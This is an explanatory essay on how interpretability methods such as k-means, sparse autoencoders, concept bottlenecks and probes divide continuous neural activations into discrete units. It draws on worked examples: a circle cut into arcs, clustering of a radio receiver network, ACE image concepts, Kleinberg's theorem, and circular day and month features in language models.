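# What interpretability loses by forcing continuous representations into discrete categories

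## Continuous representations and four ways of dividing them into units

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Each layer of a network turns one list of real numbers into another. These numbers have no names, so researchers usually describe them by sorting them into items that a person can name: groups of similar inputs, directions that stand for a topic, concepts such as "has a red beak", or answers to a yes-or-no question. These items are discrete, which means that they can be counted and that an input either falls under an item or doesn't. The underlying numbers are continuous, which means that they can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

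Dividing a continuous quantity into named units is often useful, and some networks may work with separate units. But a reader can mistake a unit produced by the researcher's settings for a part of the network. It therefore helps to know how much of each unit comes from the network, how much comes from the settings, and what information the division discarded.

### Activations, directions and manifolds

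An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. If the list has 512 entries, the activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie near one another in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the most common way of interpreting the space, in which a feature (a property of the input) corresponds to a direction, and training shapes the network to use that direction when making predictions.

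The idea has roots in word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. The vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a vector pointing from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding and its limits. GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one test of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger one.

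The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions. In its strong version every feature has a direction, and in its weak version some features do. The strong version looks false given the studies Lee and colleagues list, which found days of the week represented on a circle, numbers used in addition on a spiral, and positions in a sequence on concentric shells. The weak version is hard to refute, because no single feature without a direction would contradict it.

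Circles and spirals are examples of manifolds, smooth low-dimensional curves or surfaces along which activations vary. A circle lies in two dimensions, but a single number, the angle, locates a point on it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the direction picture to cover such shapes. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds in a large set. The direction picture is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has yet established that real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition.

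### The four methods in one notation

Write x for an activation and x̂ for a method's reconstruction of it.

K-means clustering sorts activations into groups. The researcher picks a number K, and the algorithm places K points c₁, …, c_K, called centroids, and replaces every activation by the nearest one:

x̂ = c_i, where i is the group for which ‖x − c_i‖² is smallest.

The algorithm starts with K initial centroids, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It can stop without finding the best solution, so the result may depend on the initial centroids (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*).

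A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a dictionary of m directions v₁, …, v_m:

x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m + b₀, with z_i = g(u_i·x + b_i).

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and z_i is its strength on this input. To compute z_i, the encoder takes the dot product of x and a reading vector u_i, adds an offset b_i, and applies a function g that sets most strengths to zero. Two common choices of g are ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². If g does not itself limit how many latents are active, training usually also penalises their number or total strength. The dictionary can hold many more latents than x has entries.

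K-means is the case of an SAE with one active latent whose strength is fixed at 1. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, accordingly called clustering an "extreme sparse representation". The correspondence is exact. Set both u_i and v_i equal to the centroid c_i, set b₀ to zero, and set b_i to −½‖c_i‖². Since

‖x − c_i‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(c_i·x − ½‖c_i‖²),

the latent with the largest value before g is the one whose centroid lies nearest. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove a more general version, in which a TopK SAE divides the space into regions much as k-means does and then fits a flat patch inside each region. The SAE is far more flexible. A hundred centroids give a hundred regions, while a hundred latents of which three are active at a time allow up to 161,700 combinations. On 100 points drawn from three clusters in the plane, Budd and colleagues found that the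 SAE's error was lower than that of k-means, but higher than that of a method free to choose new directions inside every cluster. That freedom has a price. A direction then has no common meaning from one cluster to the next, whereas an SAE uses one dictionary everywhere.

Concept bottleneck models, or CBMs, send the activation through a list of k concepts that people have named in advance:

s_j = g(u_j·x + a_j) for each concept j, and then y = f(s₁, …, s_k).

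The final answer y depends only on the scores s_j. The training data include a label for each concept as well as the correct answer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) shows that a CBM with a linear concept layer and non-negative scores fits the same template as an unsupervised dictionary, but a CBM learns its directions from human labels, while an SAE learns them by minimizing reconstruction error.

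A linear probe is the simplest of the four. It computes w·x + b from an activation x, with w and b trained to predict one chosen property. If the property is a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, the output estimates it. If the property is a yes-or-no label, the researcher usually sets a threshold and counts any output above it as "yes".

| Method | Continuous part | Discrete part | Set by the researcher |
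|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Positions of the centroids | The group to which x belongs | K, the distance measure, the starting points |
| SAE | Strengths z_i | The list of latents; reading a latent as on or off | Dictionary size, sparsity, the function g, the random seed |
| CBM | Scores s_j, unless someone rounds them | The list of concepts; their yes-or-no labels | Which concepts to include, who labels them, any rounding |
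| Linear probe | The output w·x + b | The label set; the answer after thresholding | The property, the labels, the threshold |

Only k-means itself produces discrete categories. With the other methods, much of the discreteness comes from how people read the output. According to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, researchers at first hoped that each SAE direction would represent one concept and that its strength would measure something like intensity or confidence. In practice, people often give a latent a short description, such as "cold weather", and then check only whether it fired.

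The choice of g affects which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged in the space. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete with one another and can separate concepts by angle, but the same number of them are active on every input, regardless of its complexity. Two SAEs with similar reconstruction error can therefore find different concepts in the same activations.

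The word "direction" can refer to two different kinds of object, such as a probe's w and a dictionary's v_i. They are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain the difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we double the scale of the first coordinate. The first entry of an arrow from one activation to another then doubles, but we must halve a probe's first weight to keep its outputs the same. To convert between the arrow, which describes a movement, and the probe, which describes a measurement, we must also choose how to measure angles and lengths.

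The same labels can yield different "truth directions" depending on the fitting method. *stefanhex's shortform* describes a toy case, taken from earlier work on truth in language models, in which activations for true statements equal those for false statements plus a fixed shift. Both groups also spread out along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the shift. The best logistic probe tilts away from the shift, which reduces the effect of the spread. If the two directions are 45 degrees apart and the spread is large, the probe's weight vector ends up about 45 degrees off the shift. Subtracting the mean of the false group from the mean of the true group recovers the shift exactly.

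### A circle divided into arcs

A small example shows how a method can return convincing units where there are none. It needs one measure, the variance explained, which is the share of the activations' variation that a reconstruction reproduces:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²), where x̄ is the mean activation.

(stefanhex warns that some SAE software averages a ratio for each activation instead, so figures from different tools may not be comparable.)

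Spread points evenly round a circle of radius 1. No stretch of the circle is denser than any other, so it contains no clusters. K-means returns K groups anyway. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization*, prove that the best division consists of K equal arcs, and the error follows from a short calculation. Each arc extends by an angle α = π/K to either side of its middle. By symmetry the mean of its points lies on the line from the centre of the circle to the middle of the arc, at a distance equal to the average of cos θ for θ between −α and α. That average is sin α/α. The points have squared length 1 and the centroid has squared length (sin α/α)², so the mean squared error is 1 − (sin α/α)². The total variance of the circle is 1. The variance explained is therefore

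(sin(π/K) / (π/K))².

This share is 41% for K = 2, 81% for K = 4, 93% for K = 7 and 98% for K = 12. For large K the remaining share is close to π²/(3K²), so doubling the number of groups cuts it to about a quarter. The circle's radius doesn't affect these shares, because the error and the total variance both grow with the square of the radius, as *Conditional Optimal Sets and the Quantization Coefficients for Some Uniform Distributions* (2024) confirms.

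Seven groups explain 93% of the variance, but rotating all seven arcs by any angle gives exactly the same fit. The researcher chose the number of groups, and chance set their boundaries. A researcher who saw only the 93% could reasonably, but mistakenly, start looking for seven names.

Letting the strengths vary does not help much by itself. Aharon and colleagues mention a variant of clustering in which the single active item may have any strength. On the circle, with four directions, this raises the variance explained from 81.1% to 81.8%. The gain is small because changing the strength moves the reconstruction along a line through the centre, while the points vary mostly across that line. Allowing two latents to be active at once helps much more. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down reproduce every point on the circle exactly if each latent's strength is the point's coordinate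 in that direction, or zero when that coordinate is negative. Yet each latent fires over half the circle, and any rotation of the four works equally well, so the circle does not determine which four to use.

Real activations raise the same difficulty. stefanhex ran k-means on activations from a Pythia language model and found that it explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. The test was meant to find out whether the SAEs' high scores showed that activations are sums of sparse features. stefanhex judged that the corrected result isn't evidence for or against SAEs. That seems right, because a high score shows that a description is accurate, and many incompatible descriptions can be accurate.

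### What a division can lose

Some of the losses concern the relations between units. On a circle cut into seven arcs, group 3 lies next to groups 2 and 4 and far from group 6. This information is in the groups' centroids, so it is lost when someone discards them and keeps only the group numbers or names. For days, temperatures or colours, the order and distances may be most of what there is to know.

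Position within a unit is also lost. With K = 7, two points 51 degrees apart can share a group, while two very close points are separated if a boundary falls between them. An SAE keeps some of this information in the strengths of its latents. Along the circle, the strength of a single ReLU latent peaks at the middle of its arc and falls off on both sides, so it shows how far a point is from the middle but not in which direction. An overlapping neighbouring latent can show the direction. Reducing both latents to "on" or "off" discards most of the information they hold together.

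A third loss is reproducibility. If two researchers cluster separate large samples from the circle, symmetry makes the angle between their two sets of arcs random. Even after they match their groups as well as possible, they will on average assign about a quarter of the points to different groups, whatever the value of K. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains the complaint that SAEs trained twice on the same data give different latents: a manifold has many equally good sets of directions, and each run finds one of them.

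The last loss appears when researchers intervene by deliberately changing an activation to see how the output responds. If we cut the circle into four arcs and try to move points from one arc to the next by adding the difference between the two centroids, a point in the middle of its arc lands 0.91 from the centre, close to the circle's radius of 1. The points at the two ends of the arc land at 0.27 and 1.62, far from the circle, and a network whose activations had always been on the circle might respond to them unpredictably. Rotating every point by 90 degrees would have kept them all on the circle, but adding a fixed vector can't produce a rotation. In a real network, an odd output after such an intervention could mean that the unit was wrong, or only that the intervention pushed the activation outside the range the network normally uses.

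### Four tests of a unit

The simplest check is to change the number of units and see which ones remain. If the data form four tight clumps, dividing them into five groups splits one clump and leaves the other three intact. On the circle, going from four groups to five changes the width of every arc. A unit that appears at only one value of K, or at one dictionary size, depends heavily on that setting.

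Changing the random seed or drawing a fresh sample tests for the arbitrary rotations described above, but a division can pass this test even when the data have no clusters. Von Luxburg shows that an idealised k-means, one that always finds the best solution, becomes perfectly stable with enough data whenever that solution is unique, whether or not K is correct. Points spread evenly along a straight line have no clusters, but the ends of the line fix where the groups fall. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury give one best division of the line, into K equal segments, which explains 1 − 1/K² of the variance. For K = 4 that is 94%, and every researcher would find the same four groups. Changing the scale can also make a division stable. If the circle is stretched to three times its width, k-means with K = 2 will always cut it into a left half and a right half, and the variance explained rises from 41%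 to 73%. Instability is therefore a good reason to doubt a unit, but a stable unit may reflect only a boundary or the choice of coordinates.

This is why the same method should also be run on control data that lack the structure in question. Von Luxburg describes two common controls, points spread uniformly over the same range and the original points with each coordinate shuffled separately. On the circle, shuffling the vertical coordinates among the points destroys the ring and scatters the points over a square. The square's four quadrants explain 8/π² of the variance, or 81%, exactly as much as four arcs explain on the intact circle. The 81% is therefore not evidence of a circle or of four clusters. For a neural network, a natural control is an untrained copy with random weights.

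An intervention tests whether the network uses the unit. If a latent stands for cold weather, strengthening it should shift the output towards cold weather more than an equally large push in a random direction does. Interventions can also show whether the network itself has sharp boundaries between categories, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually between the centroids of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But stefanhex describes signs that the activation space of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, consists of regions within which the output barely changes, with abrupt changes at the borders. Both could be true of different layers or features. If so, whether discrete units suit a network has to be tested case by case.

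The tests also don't sort units neatly into real and invented ones. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) distinguishes two aims of clustering. A "realist" aim is to discover groups that exist independently of the analysis, while a "constructive" aim is to divide the data conveniently, perhaps to compress it, whether or not the groups differ in any deep way. Hennig adds that researchers with a realist aim can't rely on the data alone, because someone must first decide what would count as a real group. Biological species are real groups on most accounts, but so are subspecies and families, and genetic data can show clusters at every level. A real category may also produce no cluster in the data. For example, men and women might answer an attitude survey in much the same way.

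A single unit can thus reflect both structure in the activations and a choice by the researcher. Suppose that a network's activations for the names of the seven days of the week form seven tight clumps, evenly spaced around a circle. The clumps exist whether or not anyone runs k-means, and the best division into seven groups puts one clump in each. Changing the random seed won't change this division as long as the algorithm still finds it. But the researcher chose to use seven groups, and two might have separated the weekend from the working week. The seven group numbers also don't record that Thursday follows Wednesday.

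## Clustering a radio receiver's activations, and the choice of how many clusters

K-means returns K groups from any data, even points spread evenly around a circle. HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, can leave points out of every cluster, so its output can show that the data doesn't divide well into clusters. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) applied HDBSCAN to the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that does the job of a radio receiver. They were looking for separate concepts that the network had learned, but found a single gradual variation, ordered by how noisy the signal was.

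### The receiver and the clustering pipeline

A receiver must recover the transmitted bits from a signal that noise, echoes and movement have distorted. DeepRx takes half a millisecond of signal, laid out on a grid of 14 time steps and 192 frequencies for each of two antennas. For each bit, it outputs a number that measures how strongly the signal indicates a 1 rather than a 0.

People can't name a group of radio signals by looking at them, as they might with photographs, but the team could check any cluster against the physical conditions behind its inputs. They knew these conditions because they had generated all the inputs with a simulator. The conditions included the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the delay spread (how far apart in time the echoes arrive), the speed of the user's device, and which of two standard models of the surroundings the simulator had used.

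The clustering method comes from Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), who developed it for image networks in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*. They objected to the common practice of interpreting a single neuron by the inputs that excite it most, because a layer can express a concept through a combination of neurons, none of which need be at its maximum. They therefore grouped inputs by the activations of the whole layer, assuming that inputs with the same features activate it in similar ways. They chose HDBSCAN because they wanted an algorithm that had few settings, could handle many dimensions and tolerated noise.

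A DeepRx layer with 64 channels produces 14 × 192 × 64 = 172,032 numbers per input, which is too many to cluster directly. The original recipe averages each channel over the 14 × 192 grid and divides the result by the largest absolute value that the channel reaches on any input. This leaves 64 numbers per input, and the recipe compares inputs by the straight-line distance between them. The averaging is meant to discard position, because where an animal appears in a picture doesn't change which animal it is.

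Tuononen and colleagues also built a version that keeps more information. They rescaled each channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, estimated the distribution of its values over the grid as a smooth curve, and recorded the curve's height at ten points, which gives 640 numbers per input. They compared inputs using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

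HDBSCAN then estimates the density around each point from the distances to its neighbours. As a density threshold rises, points in sparse regions drop out and the rest break into separate pieces. The algorithm records these pieces as a tree, counting a split only if both parts contain some minimum number of points. One of two rules then selects clusters from the tree. The "leaf" rule takes the pieces at the tips of the branches, which are small and dense. The "excess of mass" rule favours pieces that survive over a wide range of thresholds, which are often much larger. Any point outside the chosen pieces stays unassigned. The researcher sets the minimum size and the selection rule, but not K.

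### From 2 to 585 clusters in the same activations

Bäuerle and colleagues recommended the leaf rule with a minimum size of five. With those settings, 59% to 97% of the radio samples stayed unassigned, depending on the layer and dataset size. The revised pipeline did not solve this problem, and more data made it worse. Extra samples also produced more clusters, whose average persistence (how long a cluster survives as the threshold rises) tended to fall. If the data contained a fixed set of well-separated groups, extra samples should mostly have filled in the existing clusters.

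Switching to the excess-of-mass rule brought most samples in, but put nearly all of them in one place. These are the results for one early layer, with 40,000 samples and the original averaging:

| Minimum size | Leaf: clusters | Leaf: unassigned | Excess of mass: clusters | Excess of mass: unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 585 | 37,151 | 7 | 721 |
| 5 | 101 | 38,947 | 3 | 1,614 |
| 11 | 23 | 39,410 | 2 | 8,935 |
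| 13 | 18 | 39,360 | 6 | 37,495 |
| 19 | 9 | 38,802 | 5 | 37,334 |

Every row uses the same activations, but the number of clusters ranges from 2 to 585 depending on two settings. Under the excess-of-mass rule, raising the minimum cluster size from 11 to 13 quadruples the number of unassigned samples. A researcher who had tried only one combination of settings could have reported any of these counts as the number of concepts.

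With a minimum cluster size of five and the excess-of-mass rule, the three clusters contain 38,373, 7 and 6 samples. The revised pipeline gives one cluster of 33,063 samples and seven clusters of 5 to 14. The team scored both results with DBCV, an index from −1 to 1 that compares the density inside clusters with the density between them. The first result scored 0.06 and the revised one scored 0.01.

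The samples in the largest cluster have a mean SNR of 7.5 decibels (dB) and a standard deviation of 10.1 dB. The simulator drew SNR evenly from −10 to 25 dB, which gives the same mean and the same standard deviation (35/√12, or 10.1), so knowing that a sample belongs to the cluster gives practically no information about how noisy it was. The clustering also failed to recover a real division in the inputs. Half the samples came from a model of surroundings with a direct line of sight between transmitter and receiver, and half from a model without one. The largest cluster holds 19,687 of the first kind and 18,686 of the second.

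### A continuum ordered by noise

The team also plotted the activations in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point near its original neighbours. Colouring the points by SNR showed that samples from the original pipeline lay along a single path from noisy to clean, while those from the revised pipeline formed two paths that met at the noisy end. Tuononen and colleagues point out that conventional receivers also adapt to noise gradually, without thresholds between processing modes, so an engineer would expect gradual variation.

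The UMAP evidence for a continuum is hard to rely on, because the same study shows that UMAP can mislead badly. When the team ran UMAP before clustering the last layer, HDBSCAN returned 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP it returned 139, which were easier to interpret and included clusters at the low and high ends of SNR. In the early layer, with the revised pipeline and a minimum size of 15, reducing the data to five dimensions gave 2 clusters and no unassigned samples, while reducing them to ten gave 146 clusters and 19,069 unassigned samples. The team suspect that UMAP tears continuous regions apart. If that is its main fault here, UMAP probably didn't create the continuum, since tearing would break up a continuous path. The same ordering by SNR also appeared when they applied UMAP to unprocessed activations from two other layers.

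They looked for other variables by training separate networks to predict delay spread and device speed from the activations. These networks mostly predicted values near the average. DeepRx still decodes well across the range of delays, so it apparently handles echoes without representing delay spread in an easily readable form.

The simulator supplied every level of noise equally often, so the inputs had no gaps in SNR. Recordings made at only three noise levels might well have produced three clumps in the same network. The team also attribute the ordering to learning but report no comparison with an untrained copy of the network. Noise changes the received signal itself, and an untrained network might pass much of that change on to its activations.

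A large unassigned share is weaker evidence of a continuum than the ordering by SNR, because HDBSCAN can also fail for lack of data. Points in high-dimensional space tend to be far from all their neighbours, and when the team clustered the raw activations without reducing the number of dimensions, every sample stayed unassigned. The same caution applies to the team's test on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, where the recommended settings left 73% to 95% of images unassigned. The test used 12,832 images from a collection with 1,000 classes, or about 13 per class, so a cluster of five would need more than a third of a typical class to lie close together. Unlike the radio result, this one included no variable that ordered the images, so it gives little reason to think that ResNet-50's activations form a continuum.

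### Detecting unfamiliar signals with weak clusters

The clusters were still useful for detecting unfamiliar signals. Tuononen and colleagues simulated signals with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, far above the 300-nanosecond maximum in DeepRx's training data, and checked whether HDBSCAN would place them in an existing cluster. The original pipeline placed 15.6% of these unfamiliar signals and 91.8% of familiar ones. The revised pipeline placed only two unfamiliar signals and 79.0% of familiar ones, so it detected almost all the unfamiliar signals but wrongly flagged more of the familiar ones.

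The team take this as indirect support for the quality of the clustering. It seems to show only that one enormous cluster marks out the region familiar activations occupy, and that a signal outside that region is unusual. A single boundary around the training data would also separate familiar signals from unusual ones, and the test would succeed whether the region contained twelve concepts or none. As a next step, the team suggest comparing new inputs with their nearest neighbours, which requires no clusters. They also tested only one kind of unfamiliar signal.

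If they had used k-means, the absence of groups would have been much harder to notice. If the path from noisy to clean were straight and evenly filled, k-means with K = 5 would cut it into pieces of 7 dB each and explain 96% of the variance. A researcher could easily name the pieces, from "very noisy" to "nearly clean", and report them as five learned concepts.

### Twenty-five groups per image class

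*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an influential early method for finding concepts in image networks that fixes the number of clusters in advance. ACE looks for the visual concepts behind a classifier's predictions of one class, such as "police van". It takes 50 images of the class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments can capture textures and large ones can capture whole objects. It resizes every segment, feeds it to the classifier and records the activation at a late layer. K-means then sorts the segments into 25 groups based on these activations. ACE ranks the groups by the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the group's.

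Between clustering and ranking, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, then removes groups that draw on only a few images or have few members. Fifty images with 145 segments each make 7,250 segments, and 25 groups of 40 hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards at least 86% of the segments. That share is within the range that HDBSCAN left unassigned in the radio data, but HDBSCAN drops points because they lie in sparse regions, while ACE keeps 40 per group regardless of density.

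Ghorbani and colleagues explain their choice of 25 clusters in one sentence. They also tried DBSCAN, an older density-based method, and affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters from the data. Affinity propagation typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. K-means with K = 25, followed by the pruning, gave the best results. They don't report testing other values of K.

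Their other tests measured the quality of the groups they kept. Thirty people picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. Removing the top five concepts from an image made the classifier misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

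This is good evidence that the groups are coherent and relevant, but little evidence that the network has 25 of them or that they are separate. Neighbouring points on a continuum also look alike, so an image from farther along would stand out as the intruder even without separate groups. The pruning makes the task easier because it removes the segments far from a centre, which are the most likely to lie between two groups.

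In one example from Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE returned three ocean concepts for a single class (wavy, calm and shiny water), all with similarly high importance. They left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the three should be one concept. Rerunning k-means with other values of K would have been an easy first check. A better check would have been to count the discarded segments that fall between the three centres, since separate concepts should have few segments between them.

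Fixed numbers are still common. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every concept-based method 20 concepts on all seven of its text classification tasks, from beer reviews to news topics. (The paper's own method learns its concepts during training and does not cluster.) Using the same number makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it can't reflect how many concepts each task involves.

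### Five ranges per neuron

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) takes a simpler case and clusters the activations of one neuron at a time. Earlier methods described a neuron by the image regions that produced its highest 0.5% of activations. To cover the rest as well, the paper runs k-means with K = 5 on all of a neuron's non-zero activations, which divides them into five ranges, and then searches for the label that best matches each range. A label combines up to three annotated concepts, as in "black OR blue OR sky". The best label has the largest overlap with the regions where the neuron's activation falls in that range, relative to the total area that the two cover.

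They preferred k-means to equal percentiles because they wanted all the activations for, say, cars to end up in one cluster. They compared five clusters with 10 and 15 on 50 neurons. More clusters lowered the scores slightly, and fewer than about 30% of the labels were new, so five was enough to find most of the labels their method could find. They did not report results for two, three or four clusters, so fewer than five may also have been enough.

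They also ran a control that ACE lacked, applying the method to untrained networks. Every range in those networks received a vague label, usually a union of colours, so they treated such labels as the method's default when activations are random. In a trained ResNet18, the lowest of the five ranges received a default label 93% of the time and the second lowest 37%, while the upper three almost never did. The upper ranges therefore reflect something the network learned. The lower ranges still affect the output, because deleting the activations in any single range changed between 10% and 14% of the network's predictions.

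None of this determines where the boundaries between ranges should be. One neuron responded to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rose. This could easily be a gradual change that k-means cut into five. Another neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so dividing its activations seems more natural. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend heavily on the ranges the clustering finds, and suggest comparing other algorithms.

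### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Some of this arbitrariness comes from the problem of clustering itself. Jon Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered rules that take the distances between a set of points and return a partition, in which every point belongs to exactly one group. He set out three conditions that such a rule might reasonably meet:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
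- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the rule returns it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups does not change the partition.

He proved that no rule for two or more points can meet all three. By richness, some distances d₁ lead the rule to put every point in its own group, and some distances d₂ lead it to put all the points in one group. If we multiply d₂ by a large enough number, every distance becomes greater than the corresponding one in d₁, and by scale invariance the rule still returns one group. But we can also get these larger distances by stretching d₁. Since d₁ puts every point in its own group, this stretches only distances between groups, so by consistency the rule must still put every point in its own group, which contradicts the earlier result of one group.

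Any two of the conditions are compatible. Single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups, meets scale invariance and consistency if it stops at a fixed K, but it fails richness because it never returns any other number of groups. K-means fails richness too, and Kleinberg showed that it also violates consistency.

The theorem concerns what a rule does over all possible distances, so it doesn't rule out clusters or imply that every value of K is equally good. Four tight clumps far apart, for example, are four groups under any sensible rule. The theorem as stated doesn't cover HDBSCAN, which can leave points unassigned and so need not produce a partition.

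The consistency condition is also open to dispute. Suppose the names of the days form one group and the names of the months another. If the five working days are moved much closer together, and so are Saturday and Sunday, no distance within a group has grown. The condition therefore requires the same two groups, but many people would now see three. In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman (2008) applied similar conditions to scores that grade a partition and showed that a score can meet them all.

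The theorem does imply that distances alone can't settle every question about grouping. A researcher who clusters activations has to give up at least one of the three conditions. Fixing K is one way to do this, but the theorem doesn't determine whether K should be 5 or 25.

### Choosing K from the data

One widely used way to choose the number of clusters, K, is to measure stability. For each candidate K, the researcher clusters many random subsamples, matches up the groups as well as possible, and measures how often two clusterings put the same point in different groups. The researcher then corrects this rate for chance disagreement, which varies with K, and picks the K with the lowest corrected rate. This works well on data with four tight clumps, because the result hardly varies at K = 4, while at K = 5 the clump that gets split can change with the sample or the starting points.

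The gap statistic compares the data with a version that has no clusters. Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie (2001) proposed it in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*. Let W_K be the total squared distance from the points to their centroids. W_K falls as K grows, even in data without groups, so its size alone can't identify a good K. The researcher therefore spreads reference points evenly over the same range, clusters them too, and computes

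Gap(K) = (average of log W_K over the reference sets) − log W_K.

The chosen K is the smallest for which Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s, where s allows for random variation between reference sets. Unlike many criteria, this one can return K = 1, which amounts to finding no clusters.

Both guides can fail on a continuum. On a circle, with reference points spread over the surrounding square, the gap is −0.41 for one group, −0.36 for two and −0.13 for four. Given enough points, the rule rejects K = 1, the right answer. For large K, each doubling of K adds about 0.69 to the gap, because the error falls as 1/K² on a curve but only as 1/K on a filled square. The increase therefore reflects how thin the circle is, and a path through activation space is thin in the same way.

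A stability check can mislead for a different reason, which is that k-means can divide a straight, evenly filled path the same way every time. If DeepRx's activations lie along such a path, k-means would probably pass the check at K = 5, and perhaps at 4 and 6. The boundaries between clusters would then depend on the path's endpoints, which are at −10 and 25 dB because the team simulated that range. Stopping the simulation at 15 dB would move every boundary, even though the network would be the same.

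## Days, years and colours in language models: how sparse dictionaries divide a curve

The noise in a radio signal varies gradually, so it isn't surprising that a receiver's activations do too. The days of the week are separate items, with nothing between Wednesday and Thursday, yet Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models arrange them in order around a circle. If each day had its own direction instead, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might find seven latents for them. An SAE has to describe the circle with straight directions, and it can do so in several ways, some of which make the circle very hard to see.

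### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues first had to decide when a two-dimensional shape is one feature and when it is two. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways. In the first, the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as latitude and longitude might be for place names. In the second, the feature is a mixture, in which some inputs lie entirely on a lower-dimensional piece, where b = 0, and the rest lie elsewhere. Giving every breed of dog its own direction produces a mixture. A feature that can't be split in either way, such as an evenly filled circle, is irreducible.

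Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so the team measured how closely they do. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts (how much one reveals about the other) over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. The days of the week in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 0.475, which set them apart from typical candidates. But read literally, the definition excludes seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon, because a line through any two misses the other five. So it matters whether anything can lie between the days.

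The team looked for candidates by clustering the latents of SAEs. Two directions can span the plane of a circle, but both would often have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large SAE should therefore spread many latents around the plane, each pointing in nearly the same direction as its neighbours. The team grouped GPT-2's latents into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions) and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters produced circles, one each for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The full shape is closer to a cone, because a third dimension, intensity, sets the circle's radius.

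The team picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the two indices, the circles came 9th, 28th and 15th, and combining the indices differently moved the months to 105th. They could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable shapes. There may not be many, or the method may miss them.

Next they tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would get by guessing. Having the circles therefore doesn't show that a model can calculate with them.

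In Mistral and Llama, the team tested how changing the position on the circle affected the answer. They reduced the activations at the day's name to the five dimensions with the most variation, and fitted a linear map from these to a unit circle with the days at equal angles. They then moved the activation to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, particularly in the weekday task.

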